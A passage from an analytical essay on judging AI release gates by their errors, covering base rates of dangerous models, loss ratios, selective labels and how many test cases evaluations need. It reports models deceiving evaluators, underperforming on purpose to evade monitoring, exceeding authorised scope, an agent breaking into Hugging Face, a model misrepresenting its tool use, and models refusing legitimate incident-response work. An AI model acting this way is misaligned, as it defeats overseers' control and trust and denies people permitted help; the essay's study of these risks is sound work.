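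Two models from 2026 examine less drastic choices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a developer that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence. Withholding it delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, for example through theft or a foreign release, and defenders take 1.43 years. Assuming exponential waiting times, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Withholding the model then leaves defenders behind the attackers it was meant to stop, though it still works against opportunists who have no other way to get a similar model.

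Commey adds up benefits and harms over time, discounts them at 35% a year, and subtracts a one-time loss for publishing weights that nobody can recall. He compares four policies:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of 2,048 parameter settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
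| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for his parameters, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of settings when he narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them. His values are illustrative, and he takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input, so L cannot be estimated from his model. The model does show two factors that affect L. L is lower if attackers will soon have a substitute anyway, because releasing a dangerous AI model then adds less harm, and if defenders need the AI model, because blocking it then does more harm. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

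In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. In their game, the developer sets that period in weeks, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, which it can also derive from the patch.

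Giving both sides a better model at the same time hardly helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses stay at about 13 to 14 units, where one unit is a week of damage from a fully exposed flaw. For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best policy is to give the defender a 24-week head start, which reduces losses by about 3.5 units compared with immediate public release. The delay itself adds 1.2 units, because Landolt and colleagues count each week of delay as a twentieth of a unit.

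Landolt and colleagues had no data for that price, so they tried a range of values, and the best length of the head start depends on which value is used. They also estimated each AI model's abilities, using a panel of five simulated experts running on GPT-5.1. When they varied these estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. The finding that some head start is best is therefore better supported than the specific length of 24 weeks. The game also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and that only the defender receives the model early.

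Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, giving selected partners early access through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. Such a head start makes sense for cyberattacks because defenders can write patches using the same ability. It would probably help much less against biological weapons, where defenders have no equivalent of a quick software update.

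### Cheaper ways to respond to a warning

Between release and refusal, a developer can give defenders a head start, delay the model, limit who may use it or add safeguards. If the model turns out to be safe, each of these usually causes a smaller loss than refusing to release it, so the same gate becomes useful at lower values of L.

Suppose that missing a dangerous model does 10 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, which counts as 1 unit. Of the 107 models that the example gate flags, 99 are safe and 8 are dangerous, so refusing them all does 99 units of harm and releasing them all does 80. Delaying them for a second, independent test is better than either, if the test is as accurate as the first and delaying a safe model does a tenth of the harm of refusing it. The delay then does 9.9 units of harm. The second test flags 9.9 safe models, and refusing those adds another 9.9 units.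 It also misses 1.6 dangerous models, which adds 16. The total is about 36 units, less than half the harm of either immediate choice.

Putting off an irreversible commitment can give a decision-maker time to learn more. Economists call the value of that information quasi-option value, a term the OECD traces to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the related theory of real options to companies adopting AI. A firm should generally demand more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment. But waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker can learn something and then act on it. A developer that delays a model without running further tests or improving its safeguards gets none of this benefit.

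Restricted access also keeps more options open than publishing the weights, since a provider can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copies.

Safeguards are harder to evaluate because they impose a smaller burden than refusal but may also prevent less harm. Suppose they impose a tenth of the burden and prevent 70% of the harm from a dangerous model. If the developer adds them to every flagged model and releases it, the total loss is 54 units at L = 10, compared with 119 for refusing the flagged models. At L = 100, the loss is 450 units with safeguards and 299 with refusal. In this example, refusal becomes the better response once L exceeds about 37.

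Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's response team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the requests were refused because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but such refusals should count as part of the harm from false positives.

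### When the harm cannot be undone

Expected cost is an average, so it can be a poor guide when one outcome dominates. In the example, suppose that nine of the ten dangerous models would each cost 10 units if released and the tenth would cost 910. The average is still 100, and the gate's expected cost is still 299 units. But the gate has an 80% chance of stopping the worst model, which would lower the expected cost to 117, and a 20% chance of missing it, which would raise the expected cost to 1,027. If the worst models are also the best at hiding what they can do, the gate is more likely to miss them, and its expected cost is higher than 299.

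It may also be impossible to assign a probability to a catastrophe, and so to calculate its expected harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Weitzman and other economists who argued that deep uncertainty about catastrophes justifies aggressive precaution because standard expected-utility calculations break down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is meant for risks that can't be assigned probabilities. It argues that the principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

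These are good reasons to distrust a precise value of L, but they do not give a rule for releasing models. If a miss is infinitely bad, blocking everything is better than any gate that could miss a dangerous model, and no real evaluation could justify a release. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if patients die because a treatment came too late.

A developer could instead cap the expected number of misses and then choose the rule that blocks the fewest safe models. If the cap is one dangerous release per 10,000 models, the only three-test rule in the table that meets it is the one that blocks a model if any test flags it. This rule lets through about 0.8 dangerous models per 10,000 and blocks about 2,700 safe ones. The cap still implies a judgment about L, because this rule has the lowest expected loss of the three only if a miss is at least 250 times as bad as a needless block.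 But a regulator may find it easier to say how many dangerous releases are tolerable than to choose L.

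## How rare dangerous models are

The 1% base rate in the 1,000-model example is invented, and the case against the gate depends on it. If more than 11.1% of models were dangerous, the gate would make fewer errors than releasing every model, assuming the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. Nobody has measured the real share, which depends on what "dangerous" means and which models one counts.

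### Three meanings of "dangerous"

People may call a model dangerous for any of these reasons:

- It is over a capability threshold, so it could help cause severe harm if nothing stood in the way.
- Releasing it as planned would provide the means to cause severe harm, which is what a release gate has to judge.
- Its release does lead to severe harm.

Calling these models over-threshold, dangerous and harmful keeps them apart. Their shares can differ enormously within the same pool. As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 models are over-threshold. The planned safeguards are good enough for 270 of them, which leaves 30 dangerous models. Only 3 of those ever reach someone who is both willing and able to do severe harm. The base rate is then 30%, 3% or 0.3%, depending on the meaning. (In practice, a model below every threshold can also be dangerous, for example if the developer never tested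 for the relevant ability.)

Safeguards can change how dangerous a model is without changing its capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's current flagship in several configurations, all with the same underlying model. In an early configuration, with the separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests to help evade screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The configurations with full production safeguards refused them throughout. These refusals were on one benchmark, so they don't prove that the model is safe.

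Access rules have a similar effect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model was still over the threshold, even though most users could not use the capabilities that put it there.

How rare dangerous models are depends on whether their safeguards work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, which has no safeguards, posed too great a cyber risk to release publicly, and it released a version with safeguards as Fable. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Fable could pose national security risks too if users can easily get around its safeguards.

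The definition of "dangerous" also affects how good a test looks, because an evaluation can measure capability accurately and still predict danger poorly. Suppose the example gate has its usual 80% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate for over-threshold models but doesn't account for safeguards. Of the 1,000 models above, it blocks 240 of the 300 that are over-threshold and 70 of the other 700. These 310 blocked models include 24 of the 30 dangerous ones and 286 safe ones. If we count only the dangerous models as correct blocks, the gate's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 29% and its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.7.

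### Which models to count

The base rate of dangerous models is their share of some pool of models, and every model belongs to many pools. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is a published AI model, a new frontier model (one of the most capable at its release) and the successor to a model OpenAI had already released. Dangerous models may be common in one of these pools and very rare in another. Statisticians call the choice of pool the reference-class problem.

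Published models include many small models and lightly modified copies of old ones, hardly any of which could help someone cause a catastrophe. New frontier models are few, but a much larger share of them are over-threshold. The successor of an over-threshold model is very likely to be over-threshold too, since developers rarely make their flagships less capable. But the successor may well be safe if the predecessor's safeguards have held up and also suit the new model.

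The 1,000 models in the example could be such a mixture. Suppose 30 of them are frontier models, including all 10 dangerous ones, and the gate has the same error rates for frontier models as for the rest.

| | Models | Dangerous | Misses | False positives | Errors of the gate | Errors of release-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | 30 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| **All others** | 970 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
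| **Total** | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 99 | 101 | 10 |

Nearly all the gate's errors come from testing models that were never a plausible threat. If the developer applies the gate only to the frontier models and releases the rest untested, it makes 4 errors instead of 101, with the same test and the same threshold. The base rate is 33% among frontier models and 1% overall. This works only if the developer sorts the models correctly. A small model trained specifically on virology might be dangerous, yet be released untested because it isn't a frontier model.

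In reality, the error rates probably differ between the two groups. Safe frontier models resemble dangerous models much more than small chatbots do, so the gate would probably block a larger share of safe frontier models. At a false-positive rate of 30%, it would block 6 of the 20 safe frontier models and make 8 errors in total among frontier models, still fewer than 10.

Narrowing the pool makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases to count, and the narrowest pool contains only the model in question. Developers also have to decide what counts as one case. If a release package includes the safeguards, OpenAI's early and updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra could count as two cases, one of which might have been dangerous, or as one case that OpenAI repaired before release.

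### From past frequencies to degrees of belief

Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has caused severe harm. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary harmful model and one imaginary harmless model to the count. The estimated chance that the next model will cause severe harm is then 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

The rule treats the next model as another draw from the same pool, which is wrong if each generation is more capable than the last. Twenty models that were too weak to help anyone build a weapon would have been harmless with any safeguards, so their record doesn't show whether the safeguards work, and it is weak evidence about a twenty-first model that can help.

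The share of OpenAI's models rated Critical for cybersecurity rose abruptly. GPT-6 Astra was the first to receive that rating from the company. Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Forecasts based on past frequencies would have been wrong about all three models.

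Specialists have also misjudged the pace. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

Danger does not necessarily rise with capability, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. A developer therefore can't just replace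 past frequencies with an upward trend line.

The alternative is to treat the base rate as a degree of belief, the probability someone assigns to this particular model being dangerous, given what they know. They can assign a probability of 30% even if the share of earlier models that were dangerous was different. If their judgments are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 models to which they assign that figure will be dangerous. The earlier formulas still apply. For a single model with a 30% probability of being dangerous, following the example gate has a 13% chance of leading to the wrong decision, compared with 30% for releasing the model untested.

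A developer can still start from past frequencies, then adjust for greater capability, stronger safeguards or wider access, and say how large each adjustment is. Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. The probability is still necessary, but his objection is a good reason to estimate it for a specific release plan.

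When the starting estimate is a degree of belief, a developer can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a developer starts at 10% and the example gate blocks the model, which raises the probability to 47%. If the developer had already raised its starting estimate to 47% because of the same test scores, applying the likelihood ratio again would produce 88%. The starting estimate should therefore leave out the results that the gate will use.

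Another mistake is to read a cautious statement as a confident one. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra would have been reasonable even if the probability that Astra had them was 10% or 20%. If developers classify a model as over the threshold whenever they can't rule out that it is, a count of those models will overstate how many exceed the threshold.

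### The release decisions of autumn 2026

Being over-threshold is no longer rare among the most capable models. Besides the Critical ratings for cybersecurity, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. By November, Anthropic had also met its threshold for automating AI research, partly through expected progress. These are the companies' own judgments, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that obliges it to add safeguards.

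The ratings don't show how many of these models were dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models because it considered their safeguards adequate. If that judgment was right, all three models were over the threshold but none was dangerous.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

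These were alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its users and developers intend. A dangerous-capability evaluation would not have stopped the model for these reasons. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Greater independence makes bad behaviour more serious, so a developer that estimates the base rate from capability alone will leave out some dangerous models.

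Doing worse than its predecessor on two tests doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused severe harm. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, supported OpenAI's decision to block the model but said the information released so far did not show how likely it was to cause harm. The block could have been a false positive, and because OpenAI never released the model, nobody will see what it would have done.

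OpenAI planned to release three Astra models that autumn and blocked one of them, but a block rate of one in three doesn't mean that the base rate of dangerous models was also one in three. In the 1,000-model example, the gate blocks more than ten times as many models as are dangerous. The block rate also depends on which models are counted. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, reports on the safety of GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the same generation. Adding GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the pool would lower the block rate from one in three to one in five.

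Anthropic's pause on general releases had more to do with safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers meant to detect misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company gave its researchers six more weeks, with the option to extend the delay in January, and limited its own employees' use of one model.

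Anthropic's pause is evidence that a capable model can be dangerous with the safeguards available when it is first ready. If the new classifiers work, the same model will become a new, safer case. The base rate of dangerous cases may therefore be much higher among first proposals than among the packages that developers eventually release. We can't tell from the pause how many models failed to meet the standard or by how much. Johnson writes that Anthropic also meant to encourage its competitors to call for a larger halt.

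Some incidents happened before any release decision. Anthropic had already paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A count of harm from released models leaves out such cases, and a release gate could not have prevented them.

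The highest estimates of danger come from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

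The employees know more about these models than outsiders do, so their fears are a reason to think the next generation is more likely to be dangerous than past releases would suggest. But those fears can't be turned into a specific probability, because Mills's sources are not a random sample of employees, and colleagues who discuss the same incidents don't form independent opinions. If the companies respond by keeping their most worrying models internal, those models will never reach the gate, and the base rate there will fall even though the companies still have the models.

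### The example at a base rate of 30%

Someone who takes these fears seriously might estimate that 30% of new frontier models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, the example gate, with its usual error rates, would block 240 of the 300 dangerous ones, miss the other 60, and block 70 of the 700 safe ones. It would make 130 errors, compared with 300 from releasing every model, and 77% of its blocks would be correct.

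| Base rate | Misses | False positives | Errors of the gate | Errors of release-all | Errors of block-everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 99 | 101 | 10 | 990 |
| 3% | 6 | 97 | 103 | 30 | 970 |
| 30% | 60 | 70 | 130 | 300 | 700 |
| 90% | 180 | 10 | 190 | 900 | 100 |

When 90% of models are dangerous, blocking every model makes fewer errors than using the gate, because most of the models that the gate passes are dangerous. The same is true at any base rate above about 82%.

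At a base rate of 30%, the gate's weakness is its misses. Of the 690 models it releases, 60 are dangerous, or 8.7%, compared with 0.2% in the original example. The gate has a lower expected loss than blocking everything only if the loss ratio L is below 10.5, whereas the limit was 446 at a base rate of 1%. Someone who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a needless block would use this gate if 1% of models were dangerous, but at 30% they would need a better test before releasing anything.

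### Where the low-base-rate argument applies

The argument is strongest for the pool of all published models. A gate with a 10% false-positive rate would hold back a great many harmless models, and almost any sensible way of separating out the frontier models first would reduce its errors. The argument also applies to updates that change little in a model whose safeguards have held up, although further training can make a model's behaviour worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

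The assumption that dangerous models are rare doesn't hold for new frontier models if "dangerous" means over a capability threshold. Most of OpenAI's recent flagships are over at least one, so testing only whether the next one is too would add little information. Tests of the model's safeguards and behaviour are more useful.

It is an open question whether new frontier models that would be dangerous with their planned safeguards are rare. The record of autumn 2026 is compatible with base rates of both 3% and 30%, and the break-even point of 11.1% lies between them. Two people who hold these views will therefore disagree about whether the gate makes fewer errors than releasing everything. If both set L at 100, however, neither would release the models untested. The person who believes 3% would follow the gate, and the person who believes 30% would block even the models that pass.

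## Estimating error rates when harm is not observed

The comparisons above all assume that we know the example gate's sensitivity and false-positive rate. A real developer would have to measure them by running the gate on models it already knows to be dangerous or safe, but it has few such models. This is the strongest practical objection to judging gates by their errors.

Labels are scarce for three reasons. Nobody sees the harm a blocked model would have done. Released models run behind safeguards that can hide how dangerous they are. There are also few dangerous models, and many of them are closely related.

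A validity coefficient needs the same labels of which models are dangerous as error rates do, so missing labels are no reason to prefer correlation. Phi is undefined among released models alone, because none of them were blocked. A developer can correlate two evaluations with each other using only their scores, but that doesn't show whether either one predicts danger. Pollanen similarly points out that you can't tell how often a test is wrong from the scores on a public leaderboard without labels or further assumptions.

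### What happens to blocked models

Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. If the software would have refused one of these applicants, D'Amour could check whether that person had defaulted, but if it would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

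*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that bail decisions therefore hide some of the outcomes that courts' risk tools are meant to predict.

A developer using the example gate knows that the gate blocked 107 models but not that 99 of them were safe, because the records would look the same if all 107 had been dangerous.

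Suppose the developer considers a more lenient gate that would release 60 of those 107 models. At a loss ratio L of 100, the change in total loss could be anything from a decrease of 60 units, if all 60 models are safe and the gate avoids 60 needless blocks, to an increase of 6,000, if all are dangerous and it adds 60 misses. D'Amour, explaining work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the width of this range is proportional to the share of cases that the old system rejects and the new one would accept. A stricter gate is easier to assess, because the developer has already released the models it would newly block.

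Getting a single estimate instead of a range requires extra assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that rejected cases are no more likely to turn out badly than accepted cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. Release gates fit these assumptions badly. A gate with a fixed threshold never releases models above its threshold, and a committee that makes exceptions probably has reasons that aren't in the records.

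Randomization helps with comparing two gates that are both in use. If a developer assigns models to the gates at random, each gate receives the same share of dangerous models on average. The unknown base rate then cancels out:

difference in false positives = difference in blocks + difference in misses.

For example, out of every 1,000 models, the single test blocks 107 and misses 2 dangerous ones, while the rule that requires two flags out of three blocks 37 and misses 1. The single test blocks 70 more models overall but one fewer dangerous model, so it has 71 more false positives. The developer can work this out without knowing whether any particular blocked model was safe.

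This method is elegant, but it would take thousands of models, and every dangerous model that was released would have to be recognized as dangerous afterward. It also assumes that the decision on one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which is doubtful for AI because an attacker who can't get one model may use a different one.

### What a quiet release shows

If nobody uses a dangerous AI model to cause severe harm, there may be no record that it was dangerous, whereas a lender's accounts show which borrowers defaulted.

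Suppose, as in the earlier invented pool, that each dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of leading to severe harm. If a gate releases six of them, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none does. A developer who counted only observed harm would then conclude that the gate had missed no dangerous models, although it had missed six.

Safeguards make it even harder to interpret a record with no observed harm. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. A good record for Fable is therefore very weak evidence about what the model could do if someone got around the classifiers.

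*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, adds that a developer may switch such filters off or configure them differently for some customers. A "safe" label therefore applies only to the package the developer tested.

The developer's own verdict is an imperfect substitute label because such verdicts are often precautionary. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, which is weaker than finding that it can. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the more capable Mythos 5 for such weapons.

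Verdicts also change. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Updating on new evidence makes sense, but any error count based on the old verdicts would need updating too.

Circularity is a worse problem. If a committee calls a model dangerous because of its evaluation scores, and the developer then checks the evaluation against the committee's verdict, the gate will look nearly perfect. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and it makes correlations too high as much as it makes error counts too low. The labels for which models are dangerous have to come from evidence that the gate didn't use, such as an uplift trial or an investigation of actual misuse.

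### Ten dangerous models

Suppose a developer does manage to collect ten models that it knows to be dangerous, and the gate blocks all ten. If the gate's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)¹⁰. That chance is still 5% when *m* is 26%, so at 95% confidence the developer can rule out only miss rates above 26%. In general, after *n* dangerous models and no misses, the upper limit is

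1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Dangerous models tested, none missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the gate blocks only eight of the ten, the limit rises to 51%. If the example gate's sensitivity of 80% was estimated from ten models, its true sensitivity could be as low as 49%.

Safe models are easier to find, but the developer needs more of them. If 1% of models are dangerous and the gate blocks 80% of those, most blocks are correct only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.8%. The developer can show this with 95% confidence by testing about 370 safe models, provided the gate blocks none of them.

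Even a loose limit on the miss rate can be enough to decide whether to use a gate. In the worst case after ten correct blocks, the miss rate is 26%. If the false-positive rate stays at 10% and the base rate at 1%, the gate is worth using when L is between about 13 and 344, compared with 12.4 and 446 in the original example. Someone who puts L at 100 could therefore rely on the gate after only ten correct blocks, provided those ten models resemble the dangerous models it will screen later.

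The ten models also have to be independent cases, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI's three models with a Critical cyber rating all came within about two months. A gate that catches one of them will probably catch the others, so catching all three is weaker evidence than catching three independent models. Pollanen gives the same warning about checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single training run.

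Kaur describes a standard correction for related prompts, which can also give a rough idea of the effect here. If cases come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Ten models from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about 3.3. Putting that into the formula above gives a limit of roughly 59% instead of 26%. (Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic.)

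Researchers already run into these limits. *FUSE* covers twelve models and acknowledges that this limits its statistical power. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tried to measure how often one-shot audits of AI agents miss the damage the agents cause. The more capable agents caused damage on fewer tasks, which left too few cases to estimate the miss rate well. The agents also differed in model family, training data and alignment methods, so the study could not show whether greater capability reduced the damage.

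### The price of a certificate

Pollanen works out how much data it would take to guarantee a gate's reliability directly, without assuming normal curves or a particular correlation between tests. The developer first draws up a shortlist of gates. It then runs them on two labelled samples, one of acceptable models and one of unacceptable models, and calculates two limits for each gate: the highest plausible share of unacceptable models that it releases (*U*) and the lowest plausible share of acceptable models that it releases (*S*). If the pool has Ω unacceptable models for each acceptable one, the share of released models that are acceptable is at least

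*S* / (*S* + Ω*U*).

Each limit has to be strict enough to hold for every gate on the shortlist at once. Otherwise the developer could try many gates and pick one that did well by luck.

Pollanen considers a case with 20 gates, 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one, and a target of 99% acceptable releases, with 95% confidence overall. If the developer has already shown that a gate releases at least 30% of acceptable models, the gate must release at most about 0.003% of unacceptable ones (*U*) to meet the target. To show this, the developer must test the gate on about 221,000 labelled unacceptable models without it releasing any. If the gate releases only 9.7% of acceptable models, the number rises to about 682,000.

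No developer has anything like 221,000 independent frontier models. But that figure comes from a pool where acceptable models are rare, and from a demanding target. For a gate that looks for rare dangerous models, the same calculation gives the number of safe models needed to show that 99% of blocks are correct. If the developer tests only one gate and needs only half of its blocks to be correct, about 1,230 safe models are enough, again assuming that the gate catches at least 30% of dangerous models. That is still a large number, though 180 times smaller than 221,000.

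The certificate also requires the developer to fix the shortlist before seeing the data, and not to keep rechecking the limits as data come in and stop when they look good. The developer can combine models from several releases only if the gate's error rates have stayed the same, which is unlikely when each generation is more capable than the last. If no gate earns a certificate, the gates may be bad or there may be too little data.

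### What a clean test result proves

Developers have few models but can run many prompts on each. Kaur asks what they may conclude when no prompt produces a harmful output.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a single model. Under one, it responds harmfully to a share *p* of prompts. Under the other, it does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on *n* independent prompts is

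((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If *p* is 0.1%, a clean result on all of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses would still give the worse one a 43% chance.

| | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
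| Prompts needed to halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Prompts needed to cut them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Prompts needed to cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Each time harm becomes ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty at a harm rate of 1%, but only enough to halve the odds at 0.1% and far too few at 0.01%.

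Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. We would expect about five harmful outputs at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. When the harm rate is below about 0.13%, one harmful output is the stronger evidence.

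The figures assume independent prompts, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The prompts also need to resemble what users will send. Kaur compared two test sets with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This mismatch matters less for a test of catastrophic misuse, because the messages came from ordinary users and such a test should resemble attackers' requests.

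### Harm per prompt and danger per model

Kaur's harm rate is a share of one model's prompts, whereas the base rate is a share of models. The two are easy to confuse, but neither determines the other, even if both are 1%.

A model can have a tiny harm rate and still be dangerous. If it gives usable weapons advice on 0.01% of attempts, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. For a milder harm, such as an insulting reply, the same rate might be acceptable.

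Developers can check harm rates after a release much more easily than they can check a gate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast their rates, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. Across 60 comparisons covering three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

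Some forecasts had large errors despite that correlation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues also failed to show that their forecasts were more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But the forecasts were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

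Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. The correlation with actual rates was lower, at 0.65, and the errors were much larger for behaviour typical of AI agents.

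Neither version works for rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A release also produces an enormous number of replies to check, but adds only one model to the gate's record of decisions. If the gate blocks the model, there are no public replies to compare with the forecast.

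### Testing the test

A clean result is reassuring only if the test would have found the dangerous ability had it been there. The developer can check this by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. They also need to run it on a model known to be safe, because a test that flags every model is useless too.

Kaur calls the two detection rates *q*₁ and *q*₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

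(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

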